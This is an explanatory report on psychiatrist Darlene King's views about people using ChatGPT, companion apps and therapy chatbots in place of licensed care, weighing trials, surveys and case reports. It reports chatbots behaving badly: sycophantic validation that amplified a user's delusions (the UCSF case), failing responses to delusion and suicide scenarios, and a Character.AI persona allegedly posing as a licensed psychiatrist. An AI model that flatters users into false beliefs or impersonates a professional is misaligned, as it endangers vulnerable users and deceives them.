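# Darlene King on therapy chatbots and AI companions as substitutes for mental health care

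## Who Darlene King is and which AI tools are at issue

Darlene King is an American psychiatrist and clinical informatician, meaning a doctor who also works on the computer systems hospitals use in patient care. She is an assistant professor at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. Since 2023 she has written and spoken about what chatbots mean for psychiatry. Her most recent comments concern patients who ask ChatGPT about their diagnoses and medication.

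John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, said that one in three people have used an AI chatbot for emotional support, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, an account of a January 2026 event. King argues, roughly, that AI might improve psychiatric care but that nobody yet has good enough evidence on its safety. How well her view holds up depends a good deal on which tool a person uses and whether that person also sees a clinician.

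### Training and posts

King earned a degree in mechanical engineering at the University of Texas at Austin before going to medical school, according to her speaker biography in Duke University's *AI in Psychiatric Education*. She attended medical school at UT Southwestern from 2013 to 2018, studied biomedical informatics at a University of Texas school in Houston in 2018 and 2019, and completed a psychiatry residency in 2022, serving as chief resident in her final year, according to UT Southwestern's *Darlene King, M.D*. She joined the faculty the same year. She treats adults and specialises in women's mental health, addiction and trauma.

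She also works for Parkland Health, the public hospital system in Dallas, as its physician informaticist for behavioural health. In 2023 she signed articles as Parkland's deputy medical information officer, and her profile on Doximity, a professional network for doctors, still lists that title (*Darlene Rae King MD*). At UT Southwestern she co-chairs a voluntary interest group called *Ethics in AI*, and she co-hosted its online symposium in October 2025.

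Much of King's public writing comes out of her work for the American Psychiatric Association (APA), the professional body for US psychiatrists. By June 2023 she chaired its committee on mental health information technology. UT Southwestern still lists her as chair, but that is almost certainly out of date. In July 2025 the APA's board agreed to create a single council on digital health, as King's committee and a sister committee on telepsychiatry had recommended. Both committees were to close at the end of the 2026 annual meeting, under the plan in the APA's *Council on Digital Health, Innovation, and Technology*. The meeting ended that May, according to the APA notice *Mark Rapaport, M.D., Assumes Office as APA President* (2026). Torous now chairs the council, according to the APA's *Mental Health Pathfinders*, but it is unclear whether King has a seat on it.

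King still appears on the expert panel behind the American Psychiatric Association's *App Advisor*, a guide to choosing mental health apps. The panel maintains questions for a clinician and patient to work through instead of scoring apps, partly because a score becomes outdated as soon as a developer updates the app, and partly because an app that suits one patient may not suit another. The panel met in April 2025 to update the questions and added some on AI. One harm the APA lists, which also matters for chatbots, is that an app offers a treatment that does not work and people conclude that the patient's illness resists treatment.

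### King's public statements

King's record on AI and mental health apps is small. In date order, the main items are these:

- September 27, 2021: a question-and-answer article for psychiatrists, PsychiatryOnline's *APA App Advisor* (2021). King was then a fourth-year resident, and ChatGPT was more than a year away. She advised colleagues to discuss an app much as they would discuss a medication, going over risks and benefits. Apps could give patients easier access to help, she thought, but most lacked medical confidentiality and some had no features for a crisis.
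- June 16, 2023: an opinion article for psychiatrists, PsychiatryOnline's *ChatGPT Not Yet Ready for Clinical Practice* (2023). King was writing about doctors' use of ChatGPT, and objected on grounds of source quality, privacy and accountability. An opposing view ran alongside.
- October 20, 2023: an article for APA members, PsychiatryOnline's *AI in Psychiatry* (2023), on a webinar that King had led that August with two colleagues. Patients come into it briefly. One of the takeaways is that doctors need to teach them the risks of putting personal health questions to a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT.
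- Late 2023: a review for psychiatrists in the journal *Current Psychiatry Reports*, written with colleagues. It introduces generative AI (software that produces new text or images) and concentrates on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.
- Undated, probably late 2023 or 2024: a course for mental health professionals, the American Psychiatric Association's *Considerations & Guidance*, built on slides from King. The public description is an automatic summary of those slides. It presents AI as an aid to care and not a replacement, but it is weak evidence for King's own wording.
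- January 2024: *Artificial Intelligence at APA and on the Hill*, a policy report for APA members that Doximity counts among King's articles. The positions in it are the association's.
- February 2025: an editorial with Howard Liu and Adam Brenner for *Academic Psychiatry*, introducing the journal's special edition on AI.
- October 9, 2025: a talk at Duke University on AI in psychiatric education. The university's announcement carries King's biography and no account of the argument.
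- March 30, 2026: a video feature for clinicians with an accompanying article, HCPLive's *Your Patient's New Therapist Is an AI. Now What?*. King is one of four experts in it. The article contains one remark of hers, in the editors' paraphrase, which likens using AI as a therapist to taking advice from a friend.
- April 14, 2026: an interview for clinicians, HCPLive's *Clinicians Encounter Patient Use of AI for Mental Health* (2026). This is King's fullest statement on patients who consult ChatGPT.

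Little of this material is about people who turn to a chatbot for support. In 2023 King mostly advised other psychiatrists on how to use, or not use, the technology in their own practice. The October 2023 article includes one point about patients' questions and another about confidentiality, and the subject does not appear in her articles again until the two HCPLive pieces. Both are short and mix her words with the editors'. The evidence for her views on patients' use is therefore a few hundred words from the spring of 2026, and it would be a mistake to read the firm "not yet" in the 2023 opinion article as a verdict on a patient talking to ChatGPT at home.

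### General chatbots, companion apps and therapy chatbots

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a conversational AI program built for any task. The same program that drafts cover letters will also answer someone who is too worried to sleep. OpenAI did not build ChatGPT as a mental health product, and users decide whether to use it as one.

A companion app offers a chatbot that plays a lasting friend, partner or character. On Character.AI, for instance, people hold long conversations with invented personas. These apps sell the relationship itself, whereas someone may open ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet and later start talking about a divorce.

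A therapy chatbot is a program that a company designed or marketed to deliver psychological help. Woebot is the standard historical example. Its founder, Alison Darcy, set out to ground it in psychological research, and it became the first mental health chatbot to go through a randomised trial, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2025). In such a trial, researchers randomly assign people to the treatment or a comparison group so that they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment. A good result for Woebot would therefore be much weaker evidence about ChatGPT, a different program that people use without any treatment plan, than about Woebot itself.

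These categories overlap. The Washington Examiner's *Should you trust AI chatbot therapists?* reported that one popular companion platform hosts a persona named "Therapist" that has taken part in more than 40 million conversations. Its users are on a companion app but presumably want something closer to therapy. Professional bodies also tend to define these tools broadly. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, a briefing for the American Medical Informatics Association (King is a member), Grando and Solomonides (2026) define mental health chatbots as software that simulates conversation and may deliver psychological support, typically with no clinician involved in real time. ChatGPT could fit that definition when someone uses it for comfort.

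What a tool was designed for still matters because it determines what its developer has tested and promised. The American Psychological Association (2025), a separate organisation from the APA that King works with, issued an advisory on AI chatbots and wellness apps in November. It warned that most of the technologies people use for mental health advice were not designed to give clinical feedback or treatment. Many also lack adequate safety protocols, and most have no regulatory approval.

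ChatGPT is the tool King discusses when she talks about patients. In the articles and interviews listed above, she does not discuss Character.AI, Replika (another companion app) or Woebot. Her closest remark, made in April 2026 and paraphrased by HCPLive, was that mental health tools sold directly to consumers are multiplying and could disrupt traditional models of care. Evidence about companion apps and therapy chatbots can be used to test her reasoning, but she has not taken a position on either that it could confirm or refute.

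### Licensed care, substitutes and supplements

Licensed care means assessment and treatment by a professional who holds a licence and answers to a regulator. King, for example, went to medical school, completed four years of supervised residency, and holds a Texas medical licence and certification from the national psychiatry board. Psychologists, social workers and counsellors train differently, but also under supervision, before a state lets them practise alone. However, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told KFF Health News that the term "therapy" has no legal protection, so anybody can claim to provide it.

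Clinicians and chatbots also keep different records. A clinician can consult a chart that includes earlier assessments. King said in the April interview that when an answer from ChatGPT contradicts a diagnosis, she reviews the symptoms and previous assessments with the patient. A general chatbot may retain past conversations, but these contain only what the user chose to type. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health privacy law, also requires US clinicians to keep their records confidential. Wright said that federal patient privacy protections do not extend to the therapy apps.

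Physicians remain responsible for the care they give and can be liable if they rely on AI and a patient comes to harm, King told APA members in PsychiatryOnline in 2023. A licensing board can also discipline physicians, but a chatbot has no licence to suspend. Pennsylvania recently sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots presented itself as a psychiatrist licensed in the state and supplied an invalid licence number, as a physician there recounted in KevinMD's *AI therapy chatbots are crossing into impersonation* (2026). If the allegation is right, the chatbot presented itself to users as a regulated professional when no regulator oversaw it.

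Whether a chatbot is a substitute for licensed care or a supplement to it depends on how the person uses it. Someone who cancels weekly therapy and talks to ChatGPT instead is using it as a substitute. It is a supplement if the person types out the week's worries, asks ChatGPT to help put them in order, and takes the result to the next session. Both people use the same program and might have some of the same conversation, but only the second has a clinician who hears about it and can correct a bad answer.

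King has used "augment" in two senses to describe AI's supplementary role. In October 2023, she explained that the APA speaks of "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist human decisions, not replace them. She was referring mostly to clinicians' decisions. In April 2026, discussing patients who consult ChatGPT by themselves, she said that AI would "ideally" help augment care, but that the field still needed good evidence on safety. HCPLive's editors, not King, made the less qualified statement in the March feature that AI "can augment, not replace, treatment".

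Nearly all of King's examples are of people using chatbots to supplement treatment they were still receiving. One patient asked ChatGPT during an appointment about the medication King was offering. Others have sent her ChatGPT's response to their medication plan, or printouts of whole conversations, which she usually reads and discusses with them. Someone who has replaced psychiatry with a chatbot is unlikely to come to King's clinic, so her clinical experience is probably least informative about full substitution.

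People who have never had a therapist fit the distinction less neatly. HCPLive's editors say some American waiting lists for mental health care are three to six months long. Someone who is three months from a first appointment and talks to ChatGPT every night counts as using a substitute for licensed care, but their realistic alternative is to wait.

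## Access to support and the comparison with licensed care

King grants that ChatGPT can help someone who is already a patient. According to HCPLive's report on the April 2026 interview, its answers occasionally agree with the treatment plan, which can reinforce a treatment decision and help the patient understand it. This concession is fairly narrow because it applies only to patients who already have a treatment plan. Her hope that AI would "ideally" augment care goes further, but researchers have yet to study such tools properly.

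King has never been hostile to the technology. Even in her critical June 2023 article for PsychiatryOnline, she called ChatGPT "a revolutionary tool with remarkable potential" and promised to praise it once regulation and innovation were in balance.

### The access argument

Another argument for chatbots is that care is in short supply. The US association of state mental health directors (NASMHPD) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services* that AI tools are available at any time, have no waiting lists, usually cost little and let people stay anonymous. In *Your New Therapist*, KFF Health News reporters counted about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026. One listed an annual plan at $690, while talk therapy without insurance can cost hundreds of dollars an hour.

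HCPLive's editors made the access argument in their March 2026 feature, though readers could easily attribute it to King because her remark about AI and friends directly follows their sentences on waiting lists. The editors took their figure for waiting times from a web article by Brain Health USA, so it is a rough guide at best. King does not raise waiting lists, cost or constant availability in the April interview or in her two 2023 articles for PsychiatryOnline. Her closest comment, from 2021, was about apps and easier access to help.

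### Advice from a friend

King's comparison implies fairly clearly that a friend may well give bad advice. Only the editors' paraphrase is on record, though, so the details may not be reliable.

Like a friend, ChatGPT has not spent years treating patients under supervision, although it can produce far more information about medication than most friends could. A friend also hears one side of the story and rarely sees a medical record. One patient who disputed a diagnosis told King that ChatGPT had "known me for 2 years", but long acquaintance cannot replace an assessment. Friends are also not expected to answer professionally for their mistakes. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care clinicians, Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues similarly write that AI systems can inform care but do not bear responsibility for it.

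Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, makes the same comparison for a different purpose. He told KFF Health News that chatbots are good at affirming what people feel, "like a good friend", whereas psychotherapy mostly makes people address what they have been avoiding. If he is right, a chatbot could be a poor therapist even if it never gave bad advice.

The comparison makes chatbots look better than they are in one respect. A friend can notice that someone has stopped eating or sounds drunk, and can drive over or call an ambulance. A text chatbot can only go by what the user types. Even Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built with crises in mind, responds to signs of suicidal thinking by offering a button for 911 or a hotline, and the user has to press it.

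In other respects, the comparison understates the advantages of chatbots. Therabot's users often talked to it at three in the morning, when few friends would be willing to talk, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Some people are also more candid with software. Vince Lahey, a chatbot user in Arizona, told KFF Health News that he shares more secrets with chatbots than with his therapist because he doesn't care what the chatbots think of him.

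### The case against substitution

King has not published a full argument against replacing licensed care with a chatbot. The argument below is reconstructed from her statements, with the gaps filled in.

1. Licensed care includes an assessment that draws on the patient's history, and a professional who answers for mistakes. King has made both points, the first about her own practice and the second about physicians' liability.
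2. A general chatbot gives advice without either of these. This follows from the comparison with a friend, and from King's 2023 complaint that it is hard to say who is accountable for ChatGPT's errors.
3. Someone who leaves treatment for a chatbot loses both, and could have used the chatbot without leaving. King has not said this, but the argument needs it.
4. Nobody has shown that the chatbot makes up for the loss. King's call for better evidence belongs here.
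5. Until somebody does, the burden of proof is on the replacement. King comes close to this in 2023, when she warns that people sometimes adopt a technology quickly and learn its effects later, as with social media.

The conclusion is that people should not, for now, use a general chatbot in place of licensed care. This seems right for a patient with a competent therapist, mostly because of the third premise: nothing stops that patient from using both. The first premise is weaker, because it describes licensed care as it should be. Insel, citing his former agency's research, said that most people who need care don't get it, and that 40% of those who get it receive "minimally acceptable care".

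### People who have no therapist

The third premise fails for someone who has no treatment to leave. If the realistic alternative is no help, a chatbot is worth using as long as it does more good than harm, even if it doesn't match a clinician. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist and senior author of the Therabot trial, said the US has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

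KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. That is about half the one-in-three figure that Torous gave in January, though the two figures may be based on different questions. The share was 28% among adults aged 18 to 29, and 30% among uninsured adults compared with 14% among insured adults. Of those who had used AI for mental health, 58% did not follow up with a mental health professional.

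These numbers partly support the objection. Among people who used AI for physical or mental health, 65% gave speed as a major reason. Only 19% said they could not afford a provider, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Both barriers were more common among users under 30, of whom 29% cited cost and 38% cited the lack of a provider or appointment. Most American adults have health insurance, so most people who ask AI about their mental health probably do too, although insurance does not guarantee access to a therapist.

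The 58% figure comes from just 234 people, with a margin of error of eight points either way, and some of them may have looked up a symptom and needed nothing more. KFF found that 9% of all adults had used AI to talk through personal mental health concerns, a use closer to what people mean by treating a chatbot as a therapist.

Nadkarni and colleagues describe a patient who fits the objection well. Ms A, a 27-year-old paralegal, took an antidepressant for anxiety and wanted therapy but had not found a therapist she could work with, so she began talking to a chatbot. Six months later, her score on a standard anxiety questionnaire had fallen from 16 to 8. By nine months it was 18, her work had become more stressful, and she was worried about her dependence on the chatbot. She started looking in earnest for a therapist only then. A single vignette cannot show what caused either change, but it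 suggests that a tolerable stopgap may make people slower to look for care, a risk that the phrase "no help at all" leaves out.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Most trials have compared a chatbot with little or no help, so their results are more relevant to people without a therapist than to people thinking of leaving one. Nadkarni and colleagues summarise a pooled analysis of 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants. Chatbots reduced symptoms of depression (g = −0.26) and anxiety (g = −0.19), with the clearest benefits after eight weeks, but had no substantial effect on either at the three-month follow-up.

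The number g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A negative value here means fewer symptoms in the chatbot group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.26 means the average chatbot user finished with milder depression than about 60% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

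*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, lists what the comparison groups received in 18 trials. Five trials used waiting lists, four used books, two gave no treatment and two gave participants their usual treatment. The other five used alternatives such as information alone or a daily mood rating. The review also repeats a claim that the effect on depression was similar to that of face-to-face therapy. None of the trials could establish this, because none compared a chatbot with a course of therapy with a clinician.

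In a later and larger analysis, *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, Sohn, Ha and colleagues (2026) covered 39 trials published up to October 2025. They found benefits of 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety (they report improvements as positive numbers). The effect on depression was larger in the trials they classed as clinical, at 0.64, and negligible in healthy groups. The clinical trials included some in patients with diabetes, arthritis and insomnia, so the 0.64 figure is not specific to people who need mental health treatment. Only one trial on their list recruited people waiting for treatment. It tested a single-session programme with 60 participants, all waiting for eating disorder care in Australia.

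Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials at high risk of bias, largely because participants knew which group they were in and scored their own symptoms. The researchers in 23 trials reported no systematic safety monitoring, so there is less evidence on harm than on benefit.

Other pooled analyses give different sizes for the effect on depression:

- *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* puts it at 0.55 across 27 trials, and rates the certainty of that evidence as low.
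- *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* gives 0.40, with no significant benefit for anxiety.
- *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* gives 0.46 across 11 trials, with a range of uncertainty that includes no effect.

A modest short-term benefit for depression looks likely. Its size is still unsettled, and so is how long it lasts.

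Nadkarni and colleagues describe a pilot trial that comes closest to testing a chatbot against a human professional. Researchers assigned 124 people to an AI chatbot or a nurse hotline, and anxiety and depression outcomes were comparable. But only 62 people in the chatbot group and 41 in the hotline group completed both questionnaires, and a trial that small can easily miss a real difference. Calling a nurse is also very different from a course of psychotherapy.

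### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative chatbot, meaning it composes its replies instead of choosing from prepared ones. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

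Dartmouth announced average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about body image and weight among Therabot users. The 51% figure compares users with themselves before the trial, and people on the waiting list improved too. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, gives the scores on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire. After eight weeks, scores had fallen by an average of 7.93 points among Therabot users and 4.22 among people on the waiting list, so more than half of the improvement also occurred in people without access to Therabot. The remaining gap of 3.7 points is still a good result for four to eight weeks with an app.

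Jacobson went further and called the results comparable to gold-standard cognitive therapy from outpatient providers. His comparison is with patients in other studies, who may have differed in how ill they were and how they came to treatment. Therabot's participants had volunteered through an online advertisement, and about 60% had a university degree. They rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with a therapist, but this does not show that they recovered equally well. To show that Therabot works as well as a clinician, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to one or the other, in large enough numbers to rule out a meaningful difference, and follow them for longer than eight weeks.

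Staff reviewed Therabot's messages after it sent them. According to the National Elf Service appraisal, they intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and the trial's first author, said that no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. The trial tested a chatbot supervised by a clinical team, and someone talking to ChatGPT at home has no such supervision.

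This is one reason the results do not carry over to general chatbots. Another is that Heinz's team fine-tuned Therabot on expert-curated mental health dialogues, and its development took more than 100,000 hours of human work. In a passage quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the researchers wrote that companion chatbots have not been trained or evaluated to treat clinical-level symptoms.

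The wider set of trials offers little evidence about ChatGPT. Most of Sohn and colleagues' 39 trials used chatbots that select prepared replies, and none of the chatbots they name is ChatGPT. Their pooled result for the eight generative chatbots was not statistically significant, possibly because there were so few trials. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* also reports that robust evidence for chatbots built on large language models is still lacking. ChatGPT may well help some lonely or anxious people, but the trials do not establish how many, or how often it does harm.

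Therabot's developers do not present it as a replacement for clinicians. Jacobson said in 2025 that there is "no replacement for in-person care", but hoped AI would reach people outside the system. In an August 2026 interview in VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?*, Heinz described a patient who leaves a therapy session with an assignment to face something they fear and uses the chatbot as a guide.

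## Amplified beliefs, reliance and crises

One of King's patients cited ChatGPT to dispute a diagnosis of schizophrenia. King told HCPLive in April 2026 that the patient said ChatGPT had known them for two years, did not think they had the illness and favoured some other diagnosis. The published interview does not include the alternatives or how the disagreement ended. The evidence is third-hand, since King was retelling a patient's summary of what a chatbot had written.

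### What ChatGPT lacked

Schizophrenia is a long-term illness whose symptoms include hallucinations, disorganised speech and delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly against the evidence. No blood test or scan can confirm it, so a psychiatrist diagnoses it from how the person speaks and behaves, how the symptoms develop over months, and what relatives or earlier doctors have noticed.

ChatGPT had, at most, the patient's own account. It could not see the patient lose track of a sentence or react to a voice that nobody else could hear. Carolina Pena, a counsellor at Parkland Health, where King also works, says in *Parkland expert highlights growing role of AI in mental healthcare* that licensed professionals can interpret body language and track changes over time. ChatGPT would also have had no earlier assessments unless the patient typed them in.

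The lack of other people's accounts may matter most in this illness. Someone who is certain that the neighbours are spying on them may report this to a chatbot as a fact rather than a symptom, or may not mention it at all. A sister or a previous doctor could supply the missing information, but ChatGPT can't call them.

ChatGPT can do reasonably well at diagnosis when given the relevant facts. Nadkarni and colleagues summarise a review of 60 studies in which ChatGPT was accurate at yes-or-no classifications and at listing possible diagnoses, but struggled with more complex presentations. Most of those studies used prompts that imitated clinical scenarios or patient descriptions. A patient at home chooses what to include, and wording the same facts differently can change the answer.

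King's practice of reviewing the symptoms and earlier assessments with the patient seems right, partly because psychiatrists also make mistakes. If the diagnosis is wrong, a review might reveal it, whereas overruling ChatGPT would not. The two years of conversations could also help show when the patient stopped sleeping or first became suspicious of someone, even if ChatGPT's conclusion was wrong.

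### Amplification

King explains that people go into ChatGPT with "something you want to hear" and that "it can amplify that", meaning that the chatbot can strengthen a belief or wish the user already had. HCPLive connects her remark to beliefs that diverge from clinical recommendations. Her claim is therefore fairly modest, since it concerns patients who already disagree with their doctor and come away more confident.

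The interview doesn't go into why this happens. Other psychiatrists blame sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a case report from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), says that developers design chatbots to be engaging, which makes them more likely to validate a user than to contradict one. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, who led a study of 17 reported cases of psychotic thinking among chatbot users, similarly says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that chatbots can mirror a user's beliefs and build on them with little or no disagreement.

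A chatbot can amplify a patient's belief even when its answers are accurate. Suppose a patient who doubts a diagnosis of schizophrenia asks whether stress and lack of sleep can cause strange experiences. ChatGPT correctly answers that they can. The patient then asks whether a psychiatrist might have mistaken stress for schizophrenia, which is also possible. ChatGPT bases each reply on the conversation so far, which includes a lot about stress but nothing about the voices the patient has heard for a year. After several more questions, the patient has a plausible case against the diagnosis, based mostly on what the patient chose to bring up and leave out.

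Richard Miller, a psychiatrist in Rhode Island, described this selection in the March 2026 HCPLive feature. He said patients search at length for a particular answer and often bring back cherry-picked information. People may also trust the answer more than they should, a problem known as automation bias. King's course for the American Psychiatric Association covered it, although the surviving summary is mainly about AI in clinical settings.

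The worry about delusions has some experimental support. Nadkarni and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which researchers gave therapy chatbots scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania or obsessive-compulsive behaviour. The chatbots responded inappropriately or dangerously at least 20% of the time. They did worst on delusions, where some failed in 55% of cases. The study did not measure whether bad replies to these test prompts would make anyone more ill.

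### Whether chatbots make people more ill

King had not seen AI directly worsen a patient's symptoms, according to the April interview. This is one psychiatrist's experience, and psychiatrists may not hear about much of what their patients type to AI. King's experience is still worth taking seriously because King asks patients about AI and reads the conversations they bring.

The word "directly" does not rule out indirect harm. If ChatGPT helped convince a patient that their diagnosis was wrong, the patient might stop taking antipsychotic medication, relapse weeks later and end up in hospital, even though the chatbot had produced no symptoms itself. King has not made this argument, but it follows naturally from her example.

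Pierre and colleagues describe a more direct connection in a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who had never had psychosis or mania. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

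She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed many traces he had left online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that ChatGPT was testing her. The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week.

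The woman already wanted to speak to her brother, and the chat logs show how the chatbot's replies strengthened that wish, which makes them strong evidence of amplification. She had worked with language models before and understood how they work, but that knowledge was not enough to protect her.

The logs are weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the psychosis. She had slept very little, was taking a prescription stimulant, had a mood disorder and described herself as prone to magical thinking, all of which Pierre's team lists as possible contributors. She had a second episode three months later, after her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and after she had lost more sleep because of a flight. She was using ChatGPT heavily again, but by then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions arose largely without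 its encouragement. This suggests that the other risk factors may have been enough to cause psychosis. The psychiatrists still conclude that the chatbot facilitated the first episode, rather than merely featuring in her delusion as a television might.

In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists on the case, describes three possible links between heavy chatbot use and psychosis. The chatbot use might be an early symptom, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. It might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it might make an illness that was already developing start sooner or become more severe. A single case rarely shows which explanation is right, because nobody can observe the same woman going through the same sleepless week without ChatGPT.

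A researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A chatbot is a "catalyst" if it brings on psychosis in a person with no history of it, which the researcher says could certainly happen but is "very hard to prove", especially from media reports. It is an "amplifier" if it worsens symptoms in a patient with a documented history. King used "amplify" much more narrowly, to describe an effect on beliefs, and had not seen symptoms get worse.

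### What a survey of clinicians adds

In January 2026 the New York Times published a survey of more than 100 clinicians, more than 30 of whom described emergencies involving patients and chatbots. With so many reports, such emergencies are unlikely to be limited to one hospital. King has not seen one, which is consistent with the survey, since most of the clinicians did not describe one either.

The survey cannot show how common these emergencies are. Clinicians with a dramatic case have more reason to answer a reporter's questions than those without one. Each clinician may also see hundreds of patients, so 30 in 100 clinicians could correspond to a very small share of patients. A clinician who meets someone after a breakdown has to work out what part the chatbot played, usually without a full chat log.

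So many people use chatbots that some will also develop psychosis after using one by coincidence. If, for illustration, 25 in every 100,000 adults develop psychosis each year, then 25,000 of 100 million chatbot users would become psychotic even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have been talking to a chatbot shortly beforehand. To detect an effect, researchers would need to know whether heavy users become ill more often than similar people who don't use chatbots, and whether the heavy use began before the illness.

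A larger survey by the American Psychological Association is better evidence about use. Of more than 1,200 US psychologists, 77% reported that their patients were using AI, and 35% had patients who used it as an auxiliary therapist, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Most respondents worried about potential harms, but this doesn't show that they had witnessed an emergency. The percentages are also shares of psychologists, not patients.

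López González reports that UCSF and Stanford researchers plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. This could establish the order of events much better than interviews after a crisis. The researchers would also need logs from people who used chatbots heavily and stayed well, to judge how unusual the patients' conversations were.

### Reliance

King's other concern is excessive use of chatbots and reliance on them "in place of social support", as HCPLive paraphrased her April remarks. She did not say how many hours would be excessive, which is probably sensible, since an hour a day may be harmless for someone with close friends but a bad sign for someone who has stopped seeing their friends.

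In PsychiatryOnline in 2023, King compared ChatGPT with social media, which she called addictive and linked to anxiety and depression. She did not predict that patients would become dependent on ChatGPT.

Ms A, the paralegal in the vignette by Nadkarni and colleagues, shows how reliance on a chatbot can develop while a person is getting better. She found the chatbot empathic and began depending on it throughout the day, including for emails to colleagues and conflicts in her team. By the six-month visit, her anxiety had eased and her PHQ-9 depression score had fallen from 14 to 6. She credited the chatbot with helping her to reframe negative thoughts, so a doctor who saw her only at that visit would have had little reason to object to her using it.

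By nine months her anxiety had returned and her depression score was back at 14. She had noticed that the chatbot mostly mirrored her own language, which sometimes worsened her rumination. She also felt more isolated from the peers she used to turn to. Once, when she got angry with it, it replied that its goal was to be useful and not to be liked, which upset her even more. She and her primary care doctor discussed what the chatbot was and wasn't good for, and she agreed to a higher dose of her antidepressant.

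The vignette fits King's concern closely, although stress at work could have driven both the symptoms and the dependence on the chatbot.

Reliance also makes amplification more dangerous, because someone who talks mostly to a chatbot has fewer chances to hear from a friend that an idea sounds wrong or that it's time to sleep. Based on one case they describe and on media accounts, Pierre and colleagues suggest that immersion in chatbots to the exclusion of people may be a warning sign for psychosis.

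Most people who ask a chatbot for help are probably not reliant on it. Nadkarni's team cites a study in which 13.1% of US youths had used generative AI for mental health advice. About a third of those users did so less than once a month, and 92.7% found the advice helpful. But perceived helpfulness is a poor test for reliance, because Ms A would have said the same at six months. Clinicians elsewhere share King's worry about dependency. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* analysed comments by 354 mental health professionals in several countries, and dependency was among the harms they raised. The respondents were volunteers giving opinions, so their comments can't be used to estimate how many patients become dependent.

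### Companion apps

King does not discuss companion apps in her published articles and interviews on AI, but her concern about social support applies fairly strongly to them, because a developer who sells subscriptions to a relationship has a reason to keep the user in it.

Psychologists hear of patients using AI for friendship and intimate relationships, according to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Pierre and colleagues cite a 2025 Common Sense Media survey on teenagers and AI companions in which, by their account, up to a third of the teenagers found conversations with chatbots more satisfying than those with people. This result is a reason to study whether chatbots displace friends, but it doesn't measure displacement. Teenagers who find chatbots more satisfying may still keep their friends, and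 some may have had no friends to begin with.

In Psychiatric Times (2025), Allen Frances and a co-author include Character.AI and Replika in a long list of chatbots with reported incidents. The list also includes BetterHelp and Amwell, which mainly connect people with human clinicians. It is useful as a collection of warnings, but it can't show that companion apps are riskier than ChatGPT.

### Suicidal users and other crises

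In the March HCPLive feature, Dominic Sisti, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked how chatbots would recognise a raised risk of self-harm or of harm to others. He said they also need to distinguish an investigator asking about suicide methods from a person in crisis. Pena, of Parkland Health, warned that chatbots may miss suicidal thinking. King appears in the same feature as Sisti and works for the same hospital system as Pena, so readers could mistakenly credit her with either point. Her closest remark, from 2021, was about apps with no features for a crisis. Her two 2023 articles for PsychiatryOnline and her published remarks from 2026 do not address how ChatGPT handles suicidal users.

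Frances and his co-author go furthest, arguing in Psychiatric Times that suicidal patients should not use chatbots at all. Their reason is essentially that a chatbot that tends to validate its users may also validate, and so amplify, a wish to die.

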